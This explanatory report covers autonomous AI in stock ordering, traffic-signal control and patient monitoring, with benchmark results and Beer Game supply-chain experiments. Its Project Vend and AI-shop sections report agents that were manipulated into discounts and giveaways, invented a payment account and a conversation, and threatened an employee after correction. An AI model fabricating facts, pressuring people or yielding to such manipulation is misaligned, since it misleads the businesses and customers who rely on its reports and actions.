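# Autonomous AI in inventory management, traffic-signal control and patient monitoring

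## What it means to let software make operational decisions

Operational decisions are the small, repeated choices that keep a service running, such as how many cartons of milk a shop orders for tomorrow, which approach to an intersection gets the next green light, or whether a change in a patient's breathing warrants a call to a nurse. Organisations automated some of these choices decades ago. A shop's computer reorders an item when the recorded stock falls below a set number, and a bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a heart rate crosses a limit that a clinician has set. Newer software, usually called artificial intelligence (AI), learns from data how to choose, or works out a series of steps towards a goal. Organisations sometimes let its decisions take effect without anyone checking them first.

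An agent is software that observes a situation, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out, often over many steps. A controller is a program that repeatedly makes one kind of operating decision, such as the next order or the next green light. Usage varies. One scale in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for fully autonomous AI, although most systems that people call agents are not. Vendors and newspapers use the word more loosely, so it helps to ask how any particular system chooses actions and who can stop it.

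### The decision cycle

Ordering, signal control and patient monitoring follow the same cycle. The system measures something, estimates the state of the world from the measurements, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result, which feeds the next round. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) describes modern agents as a loop of perception, cognition, planning and execution with feedback. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* describes conventional traffic software in much the same way, as gathering real-time data, assessing it with algorithms and adjusting the lights.

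A traffic-signal system in Chaoyang, a district of Beijing, carries out the whole loop from measurement to evaluation. It was working at 62 intersections by late August 2026, according to *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026). It takes measurements from navigation services, roadside video and road-network records. One agent scans for more than 30 kinds of traffic event, such as a queue backing up into the previous intersection, and analyses the cause. Another generates new signal timings, a third sends them to the lights, and two more handle coordination and evaluation. Each round of automatic inspection takes 15 to 20 minutes.

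An error can enter at any point in the loop. Measurement fails when a vehicle detector breaks, an electrode comes loose or a stock record includes a box that somebody has misplaced. *Physical AI Rewrites the Economics of the Backorder* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts that for decades warehouses checked their inventory just twice a year, and mistakes could go unnoticed for months. Suppose the record shows 40 units of a product, the shelf holds none, and the software reorders at 20. Nobody can take a unit from an empty shelf, so the record stays at 40 and the software never places the order.

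The second error in the same example is in the estimate of demand. No sensor measures demand directly, so the software infers it from sales, and a missing product has none. A program that learns from this history will treat the lack of sales as a loss of customer interest. Similarly, traffic software has to infer a queue from passing vehicles, and hospital software infers a patient's condition from a few vital signs. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists stale maps and data from mismatched times among the causes of bad estimates in transport.

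Software can make a bad choice even with a perfect estimate, because somebody has to tell it what counts as good. The retailer Alibaba's ordering system weighs empty shelves against goods that sit too long. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the system values a one-percentage-point cut in the stockout rate about as much as a two-day cut in turnover time. That weighting may be sensible for shirts, but it could be badly wrong for a medicine, and better computing would only make the software more efficient at pursuing the wrong target.

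The action itself can also go wrong. A program resends an order after losing the confirmation, and the supplier ships twice. A pump logs a dose as delivered when a blocked tube has held it back. Sabir and colleagues therefore want observed outcomes kept separate from outcomes that the system predicted or reported about itself. Even an accurate observation can mislead. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient never deteriorates, the record may look exactly like that of a false alarm.

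### Rules, trained controllers and language-model agents

Systems differ most in how they make decisions. A fixed rule is an instruction a person wrote in advance, such as "if stock falls below 20, order 50." Some rules are elaborate. Software that calculates a plan from a written formula also counts as rule-based, because an engineer can normally trace its output back to its inputs. Rules do badly in situations their writers did not foresee.

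In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score higher over the long run. This produces a controller that chooses an action for each estimated state. Nobody writes the controller's rule down, and its output can be hard to explain. *DeepStock* (2026), which presents Alibaba's ordering method, identifies this as a problem with off-the-shelf reinforcement learning. The method addresses it by building ideas from classical inventory theory into the training, including the "base stock" rule of ordering enough to bring stock back up to a target.

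In a language-model agent, a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) chooses the actions. The model receives the goal and a description of the situation, then produces a request to a tool, such as looking up a price, running a forecast or creating a purchase order for 50 units. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model produces its next request. Such an agent can use information that does not fit a database field, such as a supplier's email about a factory fire. However, it is less predictable, because two runs from the same starting point may end differently and a misleading or hostile message can change what the agent does.

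Many hospital tools combine a learned prediction with a fixed rule for acting on it. For example, a program trained on past records predicts the chance that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the tool sends an alert if that chance exceeds a set threshold.

Sabir and colleagues consider a system to be in routine use only if it has run for a sustained period within declared limits, with records of outcomes, monitoring and incidents. This excludes limited pilots and shadow mode, in which a system runs on live data but nobody carries out its decisions. Few public accounts of commercial systems contain enough detail to show that a system meets this standard, so what follows relies partly on operators' own descriptions.

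Stock ordering has the clearest case of a trained controller at scale. As of October 2025, Alibaba's reinforcement-learning system managed replenishment for all the products on its business-to-consumer platform, according to *DeepStock*. Elsewhere, fixed rules are still ordinary practice, though they are sometimes labelled AI. DashMart, DoorDash's convenience-store arm, buys stock using software from the startup Atomic. PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026) describes this as AI, while Atomic tells customers that routine orders are sent under the customers' own rules and that every number can be traced to a model and a rule. Neither case shows a language-model agent setting order quantities, but companies publish too little about their purchasing software to rule that out elsewhere.

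Fixed timing plans and conventional adaptive software control most intersections. The U.S. Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) lists several adaptive products, including SCOOT and SCATS, which both date from the 1970s. The role of language models is less clear. Sabir and colleagues searched for studies up to 3 August 2026 and found none in signal control that had gone beyond simulation or offline tests. Yet *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026) described a "large model" in use at 19 intersections in Haidian, another Beijing district. The model generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, and the system can lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds. The two accounts are compatible, because the Chinese term covers more than language models and cities can run systems that no researcher has studied. In Shanghai, AI now helps to ease congestion at more than 1,200 intersections,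 according to *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (人民網 [People's Daily Online], 2026).

Hospitals rely on threshold alarms and, increasingly, on trained prediction models. Devices that adjust treatment mostly use engineered control formulas, and reinforcement learning for treatment has largely stayed in research. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) found that work on language-model agents consisted mainly of technical validation studies, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

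### A scale of authority

How a system makes choices is separate from how much it may do by itself. A company can let a crude rule act unsupervised and limit a sophisticated agent to suggestions. Engineers have long graded systems by how much they may do alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work and later researchers refined. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Four levels are enough for inventory ordering, traffic signals and patient monitoring.

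At the lowest level of autonomy, the software advises and a person takes any action. A forecasting program suggests a quantity, and a buyer places the order. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) reports that a tool in Utah recommends changes to the offset, the delay between one intersection's green light and the next. On a hospital ward, an early-warning score marks a patient as likely to deteriorate, and the nurse decides whether to call a doctor.

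Approval means that no action takes effect until a person accepts it. Engineers often call this "human in the loop". A purchasing system drafts an order and holds it until a buyer releases it. After a crash closes a lane, traffic software prepares a new timing plan, and an operator confirms it before it loads. Dosing software calculates a new insulin rate from a blood-sugar reading, and a nurse accepts it before the infusion changes.

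Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. At DashMart, for example, software places the daily purchase orders, 90% of purchasing is automatic, and employees handle the exceptions that the software flags. An adaptive signal system in Oregon adjusts its own timings, and staff in a traffic centre can usually return such a system to a fixed plan. Many people with diabetes wear a pump that changes their insulin every few minutes in response to a glucose sensor, while they watch the readings and can intervene.

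Feng and colleagues' term "approver" can mislead, because the approver is consulted only when something fails, when the risk is high or under conditions the user has specified. This is much closer to supervision than to approval of every action. An arrangement like DashMart's also depends on the software to flag doubtful orders, so a wrong order that it doesn't flag goes out with the routine ones.

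Some systems act alone. A weighing shelf reorders printer paper when the load drops below a set weight. A detector in the road at an isolated intersection extends the green light for an approaching car, with no operator watching. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, because waiting for a doctor could kill the patient. All three typically follow fixed rules. People most readily grant this much independence to devices that have a narrow job and behaviour that engineers can test thoroughly.

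A controller that reconsiders a traffic signal every five seconds makes 17,280 choices a day at a single intersection, too many for people to approve one by one. They can instead approve the plan or the permitted range and supervise the rest, though whether supervisors notice errors is an empirical question. They can also impose authority limits, which are rules enforced outside the agent, such as a spending cap or a maximum dose.

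The system also needs a fallback, a simpler and safer mode that it enters when the controller fails or a person overrules it. A traffic signal returns to fixed timing or flashes red, and an insulin pump goes back to a preset background rate. Sabir and colleagues argue that, where errors could have material consequences, a monitor independent of the language model should be able to reject an action and trigger the fallback. In inventory management, the obvious fallback is to place no orders, but this is safe only briefly because customers and patients keep using up the stock.

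### How the three settings differ

The same level of authority carries different risks in each setting, mainly because of the time between a mistake and its consequences.

| | Stock ordering | Traffic signals | Patient monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system decides | Which items to order, how many and when | Which movements get a green light, and for how long | Whether to alert staff; in some devices, what treatment to give |
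| How often | Commonly daily or weekly for each item | Every few seconds for a green; minutes or longer for a timing plan | Continuously, or every few minutes |
| How soon harm appears | Days to months, when goods run out or expire | Seconds for a crash; minutes for a queue | Seconds to days, depending on the condition |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Often, until the supplier ships; later only at a cost | Later greens can clear a queue; nothing reverses a crash | Staff can dismiss a false alert; they cannot recover time lost to a missed one or take back a dose |
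| Who bears the harm | The business and its suppliers, then customers or patients | Drivers, cyclists, pedestrians, and people waiting for an ambulance | The patient; also staff who lose time to false alerts |

When a mistake takes time to cause harm, people have a chance to intervene, but the software can also repeat the mistake in the meantime. If the lead time (the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods) is four weeks, a program that orders daily can make the same error 28 times before the first bad delivery arrives.

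### Why a stock order can be a safety matter

Mistakes in automated ordering are mostly harmless for shirts or printer paper, but they can hurt people when the stock is medicine, blood or food. Hospitals can generally keep platelets, the blood component that helps clotting, for only five to seven days. Too small an order may delay a transfusion, and too large a one wastes donations that another hospital could have used. A pharmacy that runs out of insulin cannot make up for it with a later discount. An ordering program that misses a food recall keeps buying the contaminated product, and if a town's only grocery store runs out of infant formula, families have nowhere else in town to buy it.

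An average can hide such cases. Tail risk is the chance of rare outcomes far worse than the average. Suppose an ordering program saves a hospital pharmacy $200 on an ordinary day, but on one day in a thousand it lets a critical drug run out, causing harm that the hospital values at $300,000. Over a thousand days the savings come to $199,800, so the hospital ends up about $100,000 worse off. If the bad days occur independently, a hundred-day pilot has roughly a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case the hospital would see a saving of $20,000.

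## How AI agents decide what stock to order

A shop has to order goods before it knows how many customers will want them. Operations research, the mathematics of running organisations, has a standard rule for deciding how much to order. Much ordering software still uses some version of this rule, and researchers compare newer methods with it.

### The standard ordering rule

The rule first compares the cost of stocking too little with the cost of stocking too much. Let p be the profit on each unit sold and h the cost of holding one unsold unit for a day. An extra unit earns the shop p if a customer wants it and costs h if nobody does. Extra units are worth stocking until the chance that stock covers demand reaches p/(p+h).

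If an extra unit of a product earns $9 when it sells (p) and costs $1 when it doesn't (h), the ratio p/(p + h) is 9/10, so the shop should stock enough to meet demand on nine days out of ten. At that stock level, one more unit has a 10% chance of earning $9 and a 90% chance of costing $1, so its expected gain and expected cost are both 90 cents.

The next step turns this ratio into a target stock level. Suppose the product sells 20 units a day on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much sales vary from day to day) of 5. The lead time is three days, and the shop reviews its stock daily. Today's order has to last through the three days of waiting and the day after them, so the shop plans for four days of demand, or 80 units on average. The variation grows more slowly than the average because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. Over four days the standard deviation is 5 ×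 √4 = 10. If demand follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, covering 90% of cases takes 1.28 standard deviations above the average:

Target = 80 + (1.28 × 10) ≈ 93 units

Finally, the shop subtracts the stock it has on hand and on order. With 40 units on hand and 30 on order, it should buy 93 − 40 − 30 = 23 units. An agent that leaves out the units on order would buy 53 instead.

The damage grows if the agent makes the same mistake every day. Suppose demand stays at 20 a day and the 30 units on order arrive ten at a time. The shelf empties while the agent waits, so it orders 53, then 63, 73 and 83 units. By the time the first of these deliveries arrives, it has bought 272 units, when it would have bought 83 under the correct rule. Stock eventually peaks at 232, more than eleven days of sales.

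*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the rule that also caps each order at roughly one day's demand plus a safety margin. In this example the cap is 28 units, so the forgetful agent would buy 112 units over the four days instead of 272. The cap removes most of the excess but doesn't correct the agent's mistake.

The rule is exactly optimal only in simple cases, such as immediate delivery and normally distributed demand. When goods take time to arrive and customers shop elsewhere if an item is out of stock, the exact answer is too hard to compute, but the rule is a good approximation. Its basic form also assumes that future demand will look like past demand and that every order will arrive on time.

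### Where a language model helps

Baek and colleagues tested whether a language model could make up for those assumptions. Their test, InventoryBench, has 1,320 simulated ordering problems, each covering one product over about 50 rounds. The researchers generated the demand for 720 problems, using patterns such as sudden jumps and gradual declines. The other 600 use the 2019 weekly sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M. Deliveries arrive immediately in a third of all the problems and after four rounds in another third. In the rest, each order is equally likely to arrive after one round, two rounds, three rounds or never.

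The researchers compared four methods. The formula can set the order alone, or the language model can. In the third method, the model sees the formula's recommendation and may override it. In the fourth, the model estimates demand and delivery times, and the formula calculates the order from those estimates. The score is the profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had anything left over, with losses counting as zero. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model:

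| Method | All problems | Reliable delivery, generated demand | Reliable delivery, H&M demand | Unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Formula advises, model decides | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Model estimates, formula decides | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

Letting the model decide with the formula's advice did best overall, scoring 21% higher than the formula alone. But that ranking depends heavily on the problems with unreliable delivery, in which a quarter of all orders never arrive. Without those problems, letting the model estimate and the formula decide did best, averaging about 0.63 against 0.61, so that method would probably work better for a shop with dependable suppliers.

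The model's judgement helped most when orders were lost. In one problem, about a strap top, the formula gave an order of zero because it counted 936 units as on the way. The model treated several long-overdue shipments as lost, estimated that 390 units were really on the way, and ordered 210. The formula counted goods that would never arrive, which was the opposite of the forgetful agent's mistake.

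The model also responds faster than the formula when demand changes. In one problem, average demand rose from 100 to 200 units. The formula weights all past sales equally, so the older figures kept its estimate too low for a long time. The model flagged a possible change after one unusually high round and treated it as real after the next. On the H&M products, it could also use the calendar and the product description, for example to expect weak swimwear sales in November.

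The same habit causes errors when the demand pattern hasn't changed. In a problem where demand varied randomly around 100, the model treated a sale of 145 units as a shift in demand and forecast 145 to 150 for the next round. Demand in that round was 115, and four rounds later it had fallen to 63. On problems with this kind of steady demand and reliable delivery, the formula scored 0.802 and the model alone scored 0.653.

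AI models can calculate orders poorly when lead times are long. With steady demand, a four-round delivery delay and equal costs for a lost sale and a leftover unit, the formula scored 0.519 and the model alone scored 0.015. The researchers found that models can struggle to keep track of goods in transit. The two scored nearly the same when a lost sale cost 19 times as much as a leftover unit, because overbuying then did little harm.

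The model also responded too little to costs. As lost sales became more expensive relative to storage, the share of rounds with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60% under the formula, but only from 74% to 76% under the model alone. The model kept a lot of extra stock whether or not it was worth the cost, which would be expensive for a product that spoils.

In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) keep the language model out of the calculation. The model asks a shopkeeper about costs, delivery times and lost sales, conventional algorithms work out the ordering policy, and the model explains the result. Costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made the decisions itself. Giving GPT-4o the correct figures didn't significantly improve its results, which suggests that its difficulty was calculating under uncertainty, not missing information. The shopkeeper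 in these tests was another language model, trained on real conversations to give vague and inconsistent answers.

Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the size of these gaps may have changed. In InventoryBench, the methods ranked similarly with Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini, but with GPT-5 Mini all three methods that involved a language model scored about 0.46. InventoryBench also makes the problem easier than in a real shop, because it reveals the full demand even when the product has run out.

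### Project Vend

A shopkeeper also has to choose products, set prices and deal with customers, some of whom will try to take advantage. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested an AI agent on these tasks in a small shop in its San Francisco office. It worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, which was built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes and exchange messages with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and played the part of the wholesaler.

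Claudius was reasonably good at what the ordering rule covers, monitoring its stock and buying more when supplies ran low. Most of its losses came from pricing and from customers who talked it into bad deals. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

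Employees persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes, and it gave some items away. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days.

Some of its errors involved made-up facts. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also described a conversation about restocking with an invented person at Andon Labs, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not establish what triggered the episode. Unlike an ordering formula, an AI agent can invent a payment account, which could cost a business money.

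Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5) and better tools. The agent could see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, and collect payment before placing a special order. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

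Anthropic considered the required checks among its most effective changes. It had less success with a second agent, which it made chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It was a poor check on Claudius because both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

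The agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An employee also convinced Claudius, without evidence, that his colleagues had voted as a bloc on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had become chief executive. *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing a version of the shop manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

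It's hard to say what caused the improvement between the phases, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and its employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. The agent also couldn't pay suppliers itself, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. The results could have been worse if it had been able to spend freely.

### AI-run shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) describes each business as run by a team of agents, in which a lead agent delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to others. People still do the physical work.

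Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* reports that the San Francisco shop opened with a budget of $100,000 and an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent, Luna, chose the shop's concept, products and prices. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that its purchasing soon attracted attention. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna often reordered products that weren't selling. A rule based on recent sales would normally have stopped reordering them, because its demand estimate would have fallen towards zero.

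By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report quoted on Slashdot. The reporter also wrote that people still had to approve the agent's decisions, which, if true, means that approval did not prevent the losses.

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. AP (2026) reported that Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a very small café. It bought far too much bread on some days and on others missed the bakeries' order deadlines, which forced the staff to take sandwiches off the menu.

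Andon Labs' explanation closely matches the worked example. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its "context window", and once the record of an earlier order no longer fits, the agent has no memory of it. An old remedy is to add up everything on order in an ordinary database and have the software give the agent that total each time it makes a purchase.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. The rule in the worked example would not have prevented this, because it doesn't account for delivery fees and can order every day. When each delivery has a fixed cost, the standard remedy is to wait until stock falls to a set lower level and then order enough to reach a set upper level.

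Mona also ordered ingredients that did not suit the café's kitchen or menu. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of both purchases. An ordering formula does not account for kitchen equipment either, but it only reorders products that a person has already put on the list.

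When AP reported on the café in May, it had sold just over $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the spending had gone on one-time set-up costs. The café's finances had not improved much by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

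These trials reveal ways an agent can fail, but they can't show how it compares with a human manager. Each trial covers a single business with no similar human-run business alongside it, and many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers too. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it has begun offering the platform behind these businesses to other organisations.

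### The commercial case for automated ordering

Large retailers usually give ordering software a narrower job than Mona's. It works from structured records of sales and deliveries, and doesn't hire staff or bargain with customers. Baek and colleagues study an ordering problem with delivery delays and lost sales, which they say modern companies widely use software to solve. Alibaba and DashMart use such software at scale.

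A company probably wouldn't keep using a system at that scale if it were plainly losing money, so adoption is some evidence that the software works. But adoption doesn't show how much the software saves or whether a simpler method would have done as well. Claims of success are worth checking against figures, as the PYMNTS headline about the café and the sales that AP reported in the same month illustrate.

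The size of a claimed saving depends on what the software replaced. If the product from the worked example were delivered immediately, a manager who stocked exactly the average demand of 20 units would lose about $20 a day in missed profit and storage costs. Stocking 26 units, as the formula recommends, would reduce this to about $9, a saving of more than half without using AI. A vendor that replaces a rough rule of thumb with the textbook formula can truthfully report a large improvement, so a fair test of an AI system has to compare it with the formula, properly applied.

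Small businesses may therefore have the most to gain. Duan and colleagues note that many small and medium-sized retailers lack analysts and rely on habits such as doubling their orders before holidays. A language model that helps such a shop use the standard formula could be valuable even if it never chooses a quantity itself.

A fair test also has to consider shortages and stock levels together, because any retailer can reduce shortages by buying more. A one-point cut in the stockout rate would not justify holding goods for three extra days under Alibaba's weighting. The clearest evidence would come from randomly assigning similar products to the old and new systems over the same period, so that seasonal changes and promotions affected both.

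Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and others of forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where people could adjust the software's predictions. Small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. People may make large changes mainly when they have important information that the software lacks, such as a coming promotion. This is some evidence for letting software handle ordinary orders while people concentrate on unusual ones, although the study covered forecasts, not orders.

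A formula can calculate an order for almost nothing, so a retailer can run it every day for every product. A language model costs money each time it runs, and at the Stockholm café those costs could use up a day's takings. The model would add little for a product with steady sales and a reliable supplier. It is more likely to pay for itself when a shipment is overdue or demand has suddenly changed, and when the order is large enough for a mistake to be expensive.

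## How ordering errors spread through a supply chain

A company's orders make up the demand its supplier sees. If a shop's software orders 53 units when the shop needs 23, the wholesaler sees a jump in sales and may order extra from its own supplier, even though customers want no more than before. Swings in orders often grow this way as they pass from the shop back to the factory, which operations researchers call the bullwhip effect.

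### The Beer Game

The standard way to teach the bullwhip effect is the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. Storing a case costs 0.50 a week, and a case that a customer is still waiting for costs 1.00. In a typical version, an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. The players all want to keep the whole chain's costs low, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

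In the standard beer game, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This change can cause large swings in orders. For a simplified example, suppose that orders reach the supplier at once and beer arrives a week later. Each company wants enough beer, on hand and on order, to cover two weeks, and it expects demand in every future week to match the latest week's. At first each company has eight cases. When customers buy eight, the retailer has none left and orders 16 to cover the next two weeks. The wholesaler, used to orders of four, now expects 16 a week and orders 40. The distributor then orders 112, and the factory brews 328.

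A week later the retailer orders only eight cases, and the wholesaler has more than it needs and orders nothing. The factory is left with 224, enough for 28 weeks of sales.

Every company in this example counts its stock correctly, but each one treats a single order as a lasting trend. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) lists three other business causes from earlier research: ordering in large batches, ordering extra when supplies are rationed, and reacting to price changes. When experimenters removed all four causes from the game, the swings persisted, partly because players failed to count goods already on order.

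### Agents in place of players

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced each player with a language-model agent. They ran every set-up 30 times with the same customer demand and the same instructions. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams.

The best agents averaged costs of 652 in a 20-week game, 80% less than the student teams' 3,207. These agents also had a spending cap and received information on current customer demand. The paper's text names the model as Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, but its results table lists a different Qwen model.

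The 80% figure is high largely because four of the 11 student runs cost more than 4,700 each, which raised the student average. Compared with the median student run, which cost 1,735, the agents saved 62%. The best student team, at 695.5, came within 7% of the agents. The researchers had already excluded a twelfth run, which cost 208,920 and would have made the agents look far better.

The average also hides how much the agents' results varied. These are the costs in a 25-week game, without a cap or shared information:

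| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, although the game had not changed. Four of the six student teams that the researchers counted in the 25-week game had lower costs than the model's average.

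Students' results varied even more than the agents', from 1,582.5 to 14,755 over 25 weeks. That is less surprising because each team had different people, whereas a company that buys one AI system would expect it to behave much the same way each time.

Older models did much worse. GPT-4o mini incurred more than twice the costs of the average student team, and Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

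### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues call this instability "agent bullwhip". It is the growth, along the chain and over time, of differences between repeated runs of the same AI agents under the same demand. To measure it, they take one week of the game and compare a company's orders in that week across all the runs. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, captures how much those orders differ. The measure for each step in the chain is a ratio:

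Agent bullwhip ratio = run-to-run variance of a company's orders ÷ run-to-run variance of its customer's orders

A ratio above 1 means that the variance grew at that step. The ratios multiply over the three steps from the retailer to the factory, so if each ratio is 2, the variance at the factory is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the variance at the retailer. A standard deviation of one case of beer at the retailer then becomes almost three cases at the factory.

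The ordinary bullwhip effect is about swings from week to week within one run. A factory that brews 4, 20, 4 and 20 cases in every run has large swings but no agent bullwhip, because all the runs are identical.

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 barely varied between runs, while the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely. The variation at each company also grew during the game. An agent that orders a few extra cases in week 3 has different stock in week 6, so it faces different decisions from then on.

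In a real market, demand varies too. Long and colleagues therefore split the variance of an order into two parts:

Total variance = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance between runs with the same demand pattern

The variance in an agent's orders has a demand-driven part and a decision-driven part. Suppose demand is equally likely to be weak or strong, and a distributor's agent orders an average of 10 cases when it is weak and 20 when it is strong. In both situations, its orders vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3. The demand-driven variance is 25, because each average is 5 away from the overall average of 15. The decision-driven variance is 3², or 9. Better information about sales could reduce the demand-driven variance, but the decision-driven variance would remain even if demand were perfectly known.

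To test for the second part alone, the researchers held customer demand at four cases every week, so demand could not cause differences between runs. Orders still differed from run to run, a little at the retailer and more at the companies further up the chain and later in the game.

Long and colleagues asked the models for 10 answers for every order, then for 100, and used the most common one, but the runs differed about as much as before. Using the median answer gave similar results. Taking the most common answer should have helped if the answers were simply noisy. They concluded that the models had no stable policy for ordering. Taking the most common answer also doesn't correct a model that overreacts to a backlog in most of its answers.

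Their mathematical model suggests another reason. It describes a chain in which each company follows the standard ordering rule but makes random errors. Let θ be the number of weeks of demand that a company wants to cover, and λ the weight it gives to the latest order when it forecasts. As orders pass up the chain, the variance they carry grows at each company by a factor of at least:

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

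In the beer example, each company covers two weeks (θ = 2) and looks only at the latest order (λ = 1), so Γ is 13. If each company gave the latest order a weight of 0.2 and relied more on its earlier forecast, Γ would be about 2.

Each company also adds its own errors. If those errors are equally large at every company and Γ is 2, the factory's decision-driven variance is at least 15 times the retailer's. Voting may make each error smaller, but the chain magnifies whatever remains. The model is simplified and allows negative orders, so the exact figures would not apply to a real chain.

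### Budget caps, shared information and training

Long and colleagues tested several remedies. The simplest was a budget cap, which limited an agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. An agent that ran out of stock could no longer respond with a huge order. Another remedy was to tell every agent what customers were buying that week. The researchers also reworded the agents' goal, from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and storage costs. These are the changes in average cost in the 20-week game:

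| Change | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | −39% | −25% | −41% | −3% |
| Current customer demand | −38% | −18% | −25% | −7% |
| Reworded goal | −44% | +22% | −15% | +70% |

The cap and the demand figures helped every model, although Qwen had little room to improve over 20 weeks. Rewording the goal helped much less reliably. According to the paper's text, it had a negligible effect on the more advanced models, but in the results table two of them did considerably worse with the new wording. A company that adjusts its instructions for one model would need to test them again after switching to another.

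Giving agents more information did not always help. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its swings cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but more advanced models did worse with these additions than with the current demand figure alone. Telling agents about stock and goods in transit helped only a little and often made the swings larger.

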